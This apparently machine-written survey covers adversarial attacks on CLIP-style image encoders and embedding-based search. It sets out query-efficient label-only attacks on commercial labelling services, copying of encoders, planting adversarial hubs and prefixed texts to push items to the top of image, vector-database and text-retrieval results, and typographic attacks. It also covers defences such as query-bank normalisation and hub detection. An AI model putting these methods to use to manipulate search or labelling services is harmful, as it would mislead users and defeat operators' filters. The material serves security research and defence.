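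Liu and colleagues tested the attack on a large CLIP vision transformer that labelled photographs from ObjectNet, which show everyday objects in unusual positions and places. The attacker saw only the top label and could change each colour value by up to 5% of the full range (about 13/255). The table shows the share of 200 images that lost their correct label.

| Query limit per image | DPAttack | ADBA |
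|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 20.5% |
| 500 | 67.5% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 61.0% |
| 3,000 | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| 40,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

With the highest limit, half of the images took 103 queries or fewer, but the average was 1,555. An attacker who can choose among many photographs can therefore use far fewer queries than one who must alter a particular photograph.

They also attacked four commercial labelling services with ImageNet photographs, in tests published in January 2026. The table gives the results for the same perturbation budget.

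| Service | ADBA's success rate | DPAttack's success rate | DPAttack's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent DetectLabel Pro | 33% | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu General Image Recognition | 65% | 90% | 20 |

With a budget of about 26/255, DPAttack succeeded on 97% to 100% of images, with an average of 16 queries.

This version of DPAttack uses an average of 20 queries, about 15 of them to choose a block size for its starting noise. That leaves only about five for improving the direction, so most of the attack's success must come from the starting noise. Apparently, the right kind of noise is enough to change the label of many images, with hardly any adjustment to the particular service.

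The comparison with ADBA may exaggerate DPAttack's advantage, because the query limit on Google, Tencent and Baidu was probably low. ADBA's successes on those services took only 26 to 28 queries on average, whereas on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 500 it averaged 128. Raising the limit on the ResNet-50 from 50 to 500 queries raised ADBA's success rate from 22.5% to 87.5%, so it might have caught up with DPAttack on the three services if the limit had been higher.

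An attack succeeds in these tests if the top label is no longer the correct one, even when the change is harmless. A commercial service may have thousands of overlapping labels, and a change from "dog" to "puppy" would harm nobody. The results show that the top label is easy to change, but not how often an attacker could get a banned product past a filter, which requires removing every label that would trigger the filter.

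### Why a chosen label takes thousands of queries

DPAttack needed about 20 queries per image with only labels, while the attack on Titan needed about 20,000 with complete embeddings. The main reason is that DPAttack was untargeted and the attack on Titan was targeted. An attack's goal can evidently affect the number of queries more than the amount of information the service returns does.

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the image gets any of 999 wrong labels. Moderate noise is often enough, so the attacker can start close to the original photograph. A targeted attack needs one particular label, such as "hen", which noise almost never produces. An attacker who sees only labels therefore usually has to start from a real picture of a hen and remove most of its differences from the original photograph.

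Liu and colleagues add that the region of images with one particular label is narrower and has a more sharply curved boundary, so a direction that works at one point soon stops working. DPAttack's starting noise helps little in finding such a region, because it has the right amounts of coarse and fine patterns but no information about where they should go. An image needs its edges in the right places to resemble a hen.

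*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same methods with both goals on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows results for HopSkipJumpAttack, an established label-only method, against a vision transformer. Each figure is the typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value that the attack still needed, in steps of 1/255.

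| Queries | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 13 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 9 |
| 20,000 | – | 6 |

The targeted attack needed 20,000 queries to get as close to the original photograph as the untargeted attack did with 5,000. The gap is even wider when the untargeted attack has a good starting direction, as DPAttack does.

### Guiding the search with surrogates

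Label-only attacks waste many queries because a random direction says very little about the best direction. Sign-OPT, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues build on, changes its current direction slightly in $q$ random ways and uses one query for each to find out whether the boundary has come closer. It then adds up the random changes, reversing those that made things worse. For an image with $D$ colour values, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient of the distance averages about

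$$
\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi D}}
$$

With 200 queries and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 to the true one, so the two are almost at a right angle. Matching a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.1 would take about 2,400 random queries. Even a fairly poor surrogate can therefore save many queries.

The difficulty is that the attacker doesn't know how good the surrogate is. Ma and colleagues solve this by testing it on the service. Let $\theta$ be the current direction, $p$ the surrogate's suggestion, $v$ the combined result of the random changes, and $\sigma$ a small step. Their method, Prior-OPT, estimates the gradient as

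$$
\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p+\frac{g(\theta+\sigma v)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v
$$

Each fraction measures how much the distance to the boundary changes after a small step in that direction. If a step in the surrogate's direction doesn't change the distance, the fraction is near zero and the method gives that direction almost no weight. Measuring the distances takes a few extra queries, but the attacker no longer has to guess how much weight to give the surrogate. With several surrogates, the formula has one term for each.

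In untargeted attacks on Swin, a transformer, the method without surrogates still needed a typical change of 35/255 per colour value after 2,000 queries. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this fell to 26/255. Adding ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced it to 12/255, and three more surrogates reduced it to 8/255. As with transfer attacks, a surrogate with a similar architecture helped most.

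Targeted attacks benefited much less. After 20,000 queries against a vision transformer, the typical change was 5.4/255 without surrogates and 8.3/255 with Prior-OPT and two surrogates. A simpler variant, which checks only whether each suggestion helps, not by how much, reached 5.0/255. Ma and colleagues point out that a direction leading to "hen" in the victim model may lead to a different label in the surrogate, so the attack must choose a substitute target for the surrogate. The surrogates and victims were all ImageNet classifiers, so an attacker using a CLIP surrogate against an unknown service might gain less.

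Surrogates can help a targeted attack more when they supply the starting point. Xu and colleagues took the universal pattern for "hen" that UnivIntruder computes on CLIP and used it to start Sign Flip Attack, which repeatedly reverses the signs of a few randomly chosen entries in a perturbation. They attacked an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that returned only labels, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Starting from the pattern reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12.

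If the average covers all the images, the other half must have taken about 4,700 queries each. The pattern therefore brings many photographs so close to the target label that a few sign changes are enough, but others still need many queries. The pattern was also well suited to this experiment, because "hen" was UnivIntruder's easiest target on ImageNet and its list of labels matched the victim's. On Titan, where few of the starting images transferred, the better start reduced the average number of queries by only 14%.

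### Turning a ranked list into a score

When a search engine returns only a ranked list, the attacker in *QAIR* wants none of the first $K$ results for the original picture to appear among the first $K$ results for the altered one. To measure partial progress, the attack gives the result in position $i$ the weight

$$
\omega_i=\frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(2^{K-j}-1\right)}
$$

To compute the score, the attacker takes every original result that still appears, multiplies the weight of its old position by the weight of its new one, and adds up the products. With $K=4$, the weights of the four positions are 7/11, 3/11, 1/11 and 0. If the list doesn't change, the score is 0.49. If the first two results swap places, it falls to 0.36. If the first result disappears and the others each move up one place, it falls to 0.20. The attacker can therefore tell that a change helped even if most of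 the original results are still there.

The attack then changes the picture slightly in a direction taken from a surrogate model, checks whether the score rises or falls, and adjusts the picture accordingly. If the score stays the same, it makes a larger change next time.

An attacker can train the surrogate on the search engine's answers. The attacker submits one picture, then submits ten of its results, then ten of the results for each of those, and so on. After 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries, the attacker has 1,111 ranked lists. Training on these lists teaches the surrogate to place higher-ranked images closer to the query than lower-ranked ones.

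In tests on online product photographs with a limit of 200 queries, a ready-made surrogate worked almost as well as the specially trained one. With random directions and a simple count of the remaining results, the attack succeeded 48.0% of the time. Directions from a downloadable ImageNet classifier raised this to 81.2%, and directions from the specially trained surrogate raised it to 83.6%. Adding the weights for rank raised it to 90.4%, with an average of 35 queries.

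A well-known attack on Bing Visual Search succeeded on 98% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an average of 33 queries each, but the result dates from 2021 and Bing has had more than five years to change its model. Training the surrogate model took 1,111 queries, which adds only about one query per picture when the attacker alters a thousand pictures but would be nearly all the queries needed to alter just one. The definition of success is also generous, because an attack counts if none of the original results remain, even if the new results show the same breed of dog.

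The more recent image-search tests by Xu and colleagues, published in October 2025, used no queries to improve the pictures, so they don't measure how much a ranked list would help an attacker.

Rank-based attacks have also spread to text retrieval. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) describes one on systems that look up passages of text for a language model. The attack replaces words in a question with synonyms and keeps a replacement if the original passages drop in the ranking while the question's meaning stays similar. Like the attack in *QAIR*, it turns changes in rank into a score, but its weights fall evenly from one position to the next, whereas those in *QAIR* roughly halve each time.

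### Training a copy of the encoder

All these attacks spend their queries on one image at a time. An attacker can instead use queries to train a copy of the service's encoder, and then run projected gradient descent on the copy for any number of images without sending further queries. This is called model extraction. If the service returns an embedding $f(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$, the attacker trains a network $h$ to reduce

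$$
\sum_i\left\|h(x_i)-f(x_i)\right\|^2
$$

*StolenEncoder* (2022) showed how to use fewer queries in this training. An encoder usually gives similar embeddings to an image and to slightly cropped or recoloured versions of it, so the attacker can query the service with only the original image and train the copy to give the returned embedding for every version.

In one comparison, a classifier built on a copy made with 1,500 queries reached 77.7% accuracy. Querying the altered versions as well took 151,500 queries and gave 76.7%, so the extra queries didn't help. Leaving out the altered versions altogether reduced accuracy to 44.5%. An encoder the attacker trained on the same images without any queries reached 66.4%.

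At Amazon's 2024 price for Titan, 1,500 queries would cost nine cents, about a fourteenth of the average cost of a successful single-image attack starting from the original photograph. This excludes the cost of training, and Titan might take far more queries to copy. *StolenEncoder* also tested its method on OpenAI's CLIP image encoder and a paid embedding service from Clarifai, so the approach is not limited to small laboratory models.

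The copy's accuracy measures how well it labels images, but an attacker needs perturbations that work on the original encoder, and whether they do depends on the two encoders' gradients. Encoders that agree on ordinary photographs can still respond differently to small changes. The tests in *QAIR* give some reason not to assume that an accurate copy will help an attack, since the surrogate trained on the victim's answers was only slightly more useful than a publicly available one.

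Commercial text encoders can also be copied. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) trained BERT, an open-weight language model, to copy OpenAI and Cohere encoders using their embeddings, and reports that the copies were accurate and cheap to make. It suggests that an attacker could use such a copy to write passages that rank highly in the original system, but the copies handle only text. When a service deliberately distorts its embeddings to make copies less accurate, *BESA* (2025) tries to undo the distortion before training the copy.

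*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that researchers have exaggerated how cost-effective copying a model is, at least for classifiers that return probabilities. Sophisticated extraction methods often take more expertise than training a model from scratch, and some of their expensive steps contribute little. The paper still considers extraction a serious threat because an attacker can leave those steps out.

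The attacker may also be able to skip the copying if the service runs on a public encoder, because identifying that encoder makes a white-box attack possible. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes a way to work out from a service's answers which of several candidate encoders it uses. In a case study of a service that used a downloadable ResNet-50, imitations of the service built on that encoder performed better than those built on a wrong candidate, a CLIP ViT-L/14.

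## Planting an image that many searches return

In any large collection of embeddings, a few items, called hubs, turn up in far more searches than they should. One standard test uses 5,000 COCO images with five captions each, so a perfect search engine would put every image first for five of the 25,000 captions. In their hubness study, Zhang and colleagues ranked the images with ImageBind. The strongest natural hub, an unaltered photograph, came first for 102 captions, while an adversarial hub, which an attacker makes on purpose, came first for 21,136.

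### Why the middle is a good place to be

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, explain hubs by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose embeddings $x_i$ scatter at random around a centre $c$, at an average squared distance of $m$ from it. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\|x_i-c\|^2\approx m,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2\approx 2m
$$

Two embeddings are further from each other than from the centre because they lie in different directions from it, and in many dimensions two random directions are almost at right angles. These distances also vary little, so an item at the centre can be closer to most embeddings than their nearest real neighbours are. In simulations, a point at the centre was hardly ever the nearest neighbour of the others with 10 dimensions, but could be the nearest neighbour of all of them with 1,000.

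Li and colleagues also found that almost no real text embeddings lie near their centre, so an item placed there has little competition. They inserted vectors directly into the database, whereas someone who uploads a photograph controls only the pixels and has to find a change to them that moves the embedding near the centre.

### The first attacks on CLIP search

In 2022, Zhu, Ning and colleagues, in *Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems*, did this with three of OpenAI's CLIP models. Given a list of keywords $K_1,\dots,K_N$, their attack alters an image $x$ to raise its lowest similarity $s$ to any of them:

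$$
\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{i}\ s(x+\delta,\,K_i)
$$

The attack raises the image's lowest similarity to any of the keywords, so that the image doesn't match a few of them very well and the rest poorly. In the paper's example, an advertisement for dog treats appears when people search for bald eagles or totem poles.

The same paper describes the opposite, a "least retrievable image" that matches one secret keyword and nothing else. Someone could use this to share a private photograph without strangers finding it. In the tests, such images never appeared among the first 50 results for ordinary searches, but came first for the secret keyword at least 97% of the time. Making either kind of image requires the victim model's parameters.

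*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) pursued the same goal with the titles of ten famous paintings. The real paintings had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 to their own titles. An image computed from random noise, with no limit on how much it could change, had a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 to each of the ten titles. An ordinary picture with each pixel value changed by at most 15/255 reached 0.45 to 0.49.

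A third version needs only the model's similarity scores. It feeds random inputs to part of an image generator, scores the resulting pictures with CLIP, and uses the scores to choose better inputs. This produced an image with similarities of 0.32 to 0.38, enough to match or beat every painting. But it took 18,000 rounds of about 31 pictures each, or some 560,000 pictures in total. The attacker also can't start from a picture of their choice, so this version is more useful for spoiling a search engine than for advertising.

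Freiberger and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings to occupy separate regions. Real photographs stay in the image region, so an altered image can move closer to many captions than any real photograph does. To test this, they shifted all image and text embeddings towards each other, which halved the distance between their averages. A master image that had outscored 99.9% of the real photographs for its 25 target labels outscored only 3.2% after the shift. A new image computed on the shifted model still outscored 63.2%, so narrowing the gap helps much less against an attacker who knows about the shift.

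### Moving towards the average query

Zhang and colleagues replaced the list of keywords with a single target. They take about 100 sample queries, scale their embeddings $u_i$ to length 1, and average them:

$$
c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i
$$

The attacker then chooses a picture and alters it with projected gradient descent, within a budget of 16/255, to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and $c$.

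The average query is a good target because of how its length relates to the queries:

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\cos(u_i,c)=\|c\|=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot u_j}
$$

The left side is the average similarity between $c$ and the queries, and the right side is the square root of the queries' average similarity to each other. In ImageBind, the average similarity between captions is 0.219, which has a square root of 0.47. The measured similarity between captions and their average was 0.454, about twice the typical similarity between two captions.

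Ordinary photographs are far from that point. Their average similarity is 0.014 to captions in general and 0.311 to their own correct captions. The altered image's average similarity to captions in general reached 0.392, so on average it matches a caption better than the photograph that the caption describes.

The hub does not have to align exactly with $c$. Its average similarity to the queries is 0.454 times its cosine with $c$, so an average similarity of 0.392 puts it about 30 degrees from $c$.

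With a perturbation budget of 16/255, a hub came first for 85.1% of captions on average. That share fell to 62.8% at 8/255 and rose to 90.5% at 32/255. Using more than 100 sample queries hardly helped. Aiming at the most central real query instead of the average of the queries gave a share of only 11.8%, which fits the idea that the best place for a hub is one that no real item occupies.

A single hub puts one unwanted image at the top of the results but does little other damage. The attack reduced the share of captions for which the correct image came first from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share for which it was among the first five fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%, because most correct results moved down by just one place. An attacker trying to fill the first page would need to plant several hubs.

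Search by image is harder to attack than search by text, and hubs seldom came first in it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images already lie close together in the embedding space, so a hub similar enough to a typed phrase to outrank every image may not do so when the query is an image. In the gallery of 200 bird photographs, the adversarial hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub when OpenCLIP's vision transformer ranked the images.

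### What limited access costs

All those results assume the attacker has the victim model. Zhang and colleagues also tested hubs made without it, again with COCO captions as the search queries. They ran a transfer attack on each of four models, using the other three as surrogates. They also ran a query attack, a version of Square Attack that used up to 100,000 embeddings returned by the victim model.

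| Victim model | Transfer: first | Transfer: first ten | Queries: first | Queries: first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP, partly trained | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 23.4% |

The two high transfer rates come from the pair of models that share an image encoder, so they are effectively white-box results. Against the other two victim models, the hubs typically ranked around 600th on one and 760th on the other. An image placed at random would rank around 2,500th, so the attack improved the hubs' rank, but few searchers would see results that far down.

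Hubs did not always transfer between related models either. In the illusions study, perturbations often transferred between the partly trained AudioCLIP and the ResNet-50 CLIP model, but hubs did not. Making a hub is harder because it must outrank thousands of photographs on thousands of queries. The surrogates may also have been badly balanced, since two of the three shared the vision transformer and all three had equal weight.

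The query attack worked a little on every model, regardless of architecture. Its success rates were low compared with those of the white-box attacks, but they might be enough for a spammer. A hub that ranks first for 0.7% of 25,000 captions is the top result for about 175 of them, more than the strongest natural hub on ImageBind. The attacker pays for the queries only once per hub, about $6 at Titan's 2024 price. But results varied widely between hubs, so the attacker might have to make several.

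### The Pinecone test

Probably in late 2024, Zhang and colleagues attacked a sample image-search application published by Pinecone, which sells a vector database that stores embeddings and finds the ones closest to a query. They used hubs made on OpenCLIP's vision transformer and the gallery of 200 bird photographs. The hubs came first for 7.5% of query pictures and were among the first five for 31.7%, compared with about 2.5% for a randomly chosen image.

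They describe the application's model as a proprietary variant of CLIP, but the code in Pinecone's tutorial loads a public copy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. An attacker who read the tutorial could have downloaded the same model and used it to make the hubs.

The application is also a demo, which developers run on their own computers. It computes the embeddings itself and sends them to Pinecone only for storage, so the developer chooses the encoder. The test therefore provides little evidence about the security of Pinecone's database or of any search engine that the public uses.

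It is more useful as a test of transfer. The surrogate and the victim were both CLIP vision transformers, but from different developers and with different parameters. The top-five rate was about half the 61.0% that hubs achieved when the attacker had the victim model. Hubs apparently still partly work when the two encoders are related, but not closely.

### Guessing what people search for

When an attacker has no sample of real queries, how well a hub works depends on the text used in their place. Zhang and colleagues tried three other collections. Captions of short videos worked best: the hub ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions and in the top ten for 76.8%. The figures were 10.6% and 41.9% with descriptions of sounds, and 4.8% and 23.0% with descriptions of birds.

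The order makes sense, since the captions in both COCO and the video collection describe everyday scenes. But people tend to search with only a few words, and the average of short phrases may lie some distance from the average of full-sentence captions. The tests used captions both to make the image and as search queries, so they didn't measure how much this matters.

CLIPMasterPrints also matched texts they were not made for. Freiberger and colleagues computed one image for 25 ImageNet labels and tested it on the other 975. For those labels, it scored higher than 87% of the correct photographs on average. They also made images for half of the subtypes of "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", and in most cases the similarity scores for the other half were only slightly lower. An attacker may therefore need only a rough idea of what people will search for.

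Li and colleagues attacked text databases with malicious vectors built from public collections of questions, using the same embedding model as the victim. On 10 of 14 datasets, these vectors made up more than 30% of the top ten results. On six of those, they did better than vectors built from the victim's stored documents. The attack did poorly on the four datasets where queries and documents had very similar embeddings. In text-to-image search, the embeddings of queries and gallery items are far apart, which should favour the attacker.

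### Hubs for a single topic

A picture that appears in every search is easy to notice, so a seller of camping equipment might prefer one that appears only when people search for outdoor holidays. To make such a topic hub, the attacker uses the same method but averages only queries about that topic.

Zhang and colleagues defined topics in two ways. A word hub targets every caption containing a particular word. A cluster hub targets one of 1,000 groups of captions that have similar embeddings but may not share any words.

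Word hubs ranked first for 28.6% of their target captions and for only 0.2% of captions in general. Cluster hubs ranked first for all their target captions, but also for 8.6% of the others, which made them easier to notice. Clusters were easier to target, probably because an average lies closer to its members when they are close together.

These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. An average cluster has only about 25 captions, and the attack seems to have used the same captions to make and test each hub. Another experiment avoids this by making the hubs from the video, sound and bird captions. Those cluster hubs came first for 91.1%, 96.7% and 71.6% of the COCO captions in their cluster, far more than hubs made from the same sources for all queries. However, the real captions still helped determine the cluster boundaries, which an attacker without those captions could not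 reproduce exactly.

### Query-bank normalisation

Other researchers developed query-bank normalisation to suppress natural hubs. The operator collects a bank of typical queries and lists every gallery image that ranks at the top for at least one of them. For each image $j$, the operator also stores its similarities $p_{j1},\dots,p_{jK}$ to the $K$ bank queries it matches best. When a new query arrives and the image with the highest similarity is on the list, the service replaces each image's similarity $s_j$ with

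$$
\frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\beta p_{jk}}}
$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the correction. An image that matches many bank queries has a large denominator and drops in the ranking.

Suppose $\beta$ is 20 and $K$ is 10. A hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the new query and 0.42 to each of its ten best bank queries, so its new score is about 0.05. The correct photograph has a similarity of only 0.31 to the new query. Of its ten best bank queries, one also has a similarity of 0.31 and the other nine have similarities of 0.10, so its new score is about 0.88 and it ranks first.

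A hub for one topic can look like the correct photograph in this calculation. If the bank contains only one or two queries about camping, a camping hub matches those and few others, so its denominator stays small. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on COCO with ImageBind.

| Hub aimed at | First, no defence | First, with defence | First ten, no defence | First ten, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
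| All queries | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| One word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| One cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

The topic hubs did this without being adjusted to evade the defence. However, when there was no attack, the defence raised the share of captions for which the correct image came first from 48.4% to 49.9%, because it also lowered the ranking of natural hubs.

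Keeping this defense up to date takes a lot of computation. A large service might need millions of queries in its bank, and it has to redo the calculations whenever the gallery changes. If it does so only once a day, a new hub can appear in searches until the next update adds it to the list. A faster variant compares each image with fewer bank queries. With this variant, hubs aimed at all queries ranked first in 3.3% of searches but were still in the top ten in 45.2%.

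An operator can instead look for hubs and remove them. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a Cisco tool that runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the results. It also checks whether the queries that return an item have anything in common. In galleries of about 5,000 images, they planted ten hubs aimed at all queries. Nine of the ten items the tool ranked most suspicious were hubs, and its top twenty included all ten hubs.

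Topic hubs were harder to find. Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless items that appeared in searches of every kind. The harmless items filled the top places on the tool's list of suspects, so it found none of the topic hubs. It found all ten when it used only queries about the right topic. An operator who doesn't know which topic an attacker has chosen would have to scan for each topic separately.

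### Do hubs work in large galleries?

The galleries in the hubness study held between 200 and 5,000 items, while a large marketplace has millions of images. Some of those additional images will match a given query very well, so a hub that outranks 5,000 images might not outrank a million.

The earlier work by Zhu and colleagues gives some evidence at a larger scale. The table shows how often their altered images came first.

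| Gallery | Images | Queries | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10,000 | Labels | 87.3% | 41.6% |
| Flickr30K | 31,000 | Captions | 87.6% | 40.9% |
| COCO | 123,287 | Captions | 88.6% | 41.7% |

The rates barely change as the gallery grows twelvefold. Each gallery is a different dataset with different queries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The attacker also had the victim model and chose keywords that were common in the captions, or used the labels themselves. Still, the rates should have fallen if size mattered a great deal in this range. The choice of encoder made a much larger difference. Even on the vision transformer, the altered image was among the first 50 results for 92.2% of COCO captions.

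Li and colleagues tested the effect of database size more directly, using text. For databases of 100 to 100,000 items, they measured how often the centre of the database was closer to an embedding than any stored item was. The centre lost most of this advantage as the database grew. When they divided the database into clusters of about 100 items, the centre of each cluster kept the advantage at every database size, and was the closest point for at least 74% of embeddings by cosine similarity.

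This attack needs about one planted item for every hundred real ones. In a database of a million items, that is about 10,000, which an operator would probably notice. At that ratio, the planted vectors made up between 30% and 81% of the first ten results, depending on the dataset and model. Large databases usually speed up searches with approximate methods that skip most of the stored items, but these methods gave no protection against the attack.

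The two sets of results may differ because a new document in text search can be embedded right beside a query, whereas in text-to-image search the modality gap separates every real photograph from the queries. Adding more photographs may therefore bring few competitors close to the hub.

Detection in large collections is equally uncertain. Habler and colleagues ran their tool on a million clean web passages, and none of the 1,000 most suspicious scored above 10, while hubs in their small galleries had scored 13 to 17. But they planted no hubs among the million passages, and a hub in a collection of that size might appear in fewer searches and so score lower.

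None of these experiments combines a large image gallery with limited access to the model. The transfer and query attacks on CLIP models described above were tested on galleries of at most about 5,000 images, and most of them did badly even at that scale.

### Planting a text instead of an image

Some services search in the other direction, taking a picture and returning the best-matching text, such as a caption or a product description. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026) showed that an attacker can get an unrelated text to the top of such a search by putting a few tokens (words or parts of words) in front of it.

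Their method needs the embeddings that the service returns, but not the model's parameters. It draws random sequences of tokens and puts each in front of the attacker's text. It keeps the 20% that bring the text's embedding closest to the query's, makes their tokens more likely in the next draw, and repeats. In the main experiments, this took up to 150,000 embeddings for each target query.

Chang and colleagues tested the attack on 25,000 COCO captions with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 model and 20 query images. The planted text ranked first for 10% of the images with two added tokens, 60% with three, and 100% with five. They suggest that the attack is easy because images have low similarity to their correct captions, the same weakness that image hubs exploit.

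A perfect score on only 20 images is compatible with a true success rate of about 85%. The task is also narrower than making a hub, because the attack appears to have built a separate text for each query image. The attacker therefore has to know which picture someone will search with. An attacker could plausibly know this for a manufacturer's product photograph, which thousands of shoppers might use, but not for a picture someone has just taken with their phone.

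In text-only search, planted texts seem to remain effective in large collections. Chang and colleagues used the same method on collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. With ten added tokens, the planted text was among the first five results for 94% of target queries on average. Success depended on how closely the best genuine documents matched the query, and collection size did not predict it.

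## Misleading the model with words written in the image

In a typographic attack, the attacker writes a misleading word in the picture, and the CLIP model labels the picture by the word instead of the object. The attacker needs no model parameters, queries or training data, only a guess at a label the service might use. But anyone who looks at the picture can see the word.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

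OpenAI described the attack in March 2021, two months after it announced CLIP. In the best-known example, its researchers taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, and the model labelled the apple an iPod. Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident in this label than it had been in the correct one.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report that many neurons (individual units of the network) in CLIP's image encoder respond both to a thing and to its written name. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and CLIP classified a photograph of a dog covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank.

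To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. "Trash" made the model choose "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs, and "shark" produced "great white shark" for 62.2%. "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, so the word doesn't have to be part of the label. These rates are for words the team picked by hand after searching the model's neurons and the ImageNet labels for effective ones. The team also used a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features, not a zero-shot classifier.

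### Why CLIP models learn to read

Contrastive training rewards anything that helps the encoders match an image with its caption. If the caption of a book cover repeats the title, an encoder that can read the title can pick out the right caption without representing anything else in the picture.

Captions often repeat words written in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, the collection used to train many OpenCLIP models. About 55% of the images contained text, and in 33% at least one word of the text also appeared in the caption.

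They then erased the text from images and measured how well OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 matched the images to their captions. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas shaped like the text in other images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the words. A difference of 0.03 is large for CLIP, whose scores for most matching pairs lie within a range of 0.1.

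CLIP's preference for captions that repeat the text in an image can pass to other models through training data that CLIP has filtered. The makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28, which made pairs with such captions more likely to be kept.

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on three million image-caption pairs each. A ResNet-50 trained on a random sample reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet. One trained only on images containing text that their captions didn't repeat reached 19.3%. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 3.1%. Text in training images therefore harms object recognition mainly when the captions repeat it.

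### The parts of the network that carry the word

A vision transformer divides an image into squares and collects information from them in an extra vector called the class token, which becomes the embedding. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much information the class token takes from each square.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how well simple classifiers could identify the object and the written word in an image from the class token at each layer of five OpenCLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, until a classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

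To find the heads responsible, they added words near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head the score

$$
T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in W}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}
$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to square $t$ of image $x$ through that head, and $W$ is the set of squares containing the word. Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to the image that falls on the text. Most heads paid the text no special attention, but a few in the second half of the network had very high scores.

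A high score doesn't prove that a head causes the error, so Hufe and colleagues changed the selected heads' attention directly. Shifting attention from the image to the class token itself reduced the written word's influence on the label, and shifting it the other way increased that influence.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to find these heads without labelled images. The method breaks each head's output into features and collects the images that activate each feature most. A feature probably represents an object if its images resemble one another, such as a set of Siamese cats, and text if they have little in common except similar lettering. In some heads, nearly all the features are of one kind.

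CLIP's embedding of an image still represents the object when a misleading word is written on it. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) gives the example of a stingray with "tape player" written on it. With ordinary labels, "stingray" matches the animal and "tape player" matches the writing, and CLIP often chooses the label that matches the writing. It mostly avoided such errors when every candidate label mentioned the writing, as in the paper's "an image of a stingray with the word 'tape player' written on it".

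### Results on real photographs

The largest test with real objects is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,162 photographs taken by nine people. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and the set covers 660 objects and 206 words. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues also made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note, then had 99 CLIP models choose between the object and the word as the label.

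On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the word than without it. The table shows some of the models.

| Image encoder | Training data | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% |
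| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
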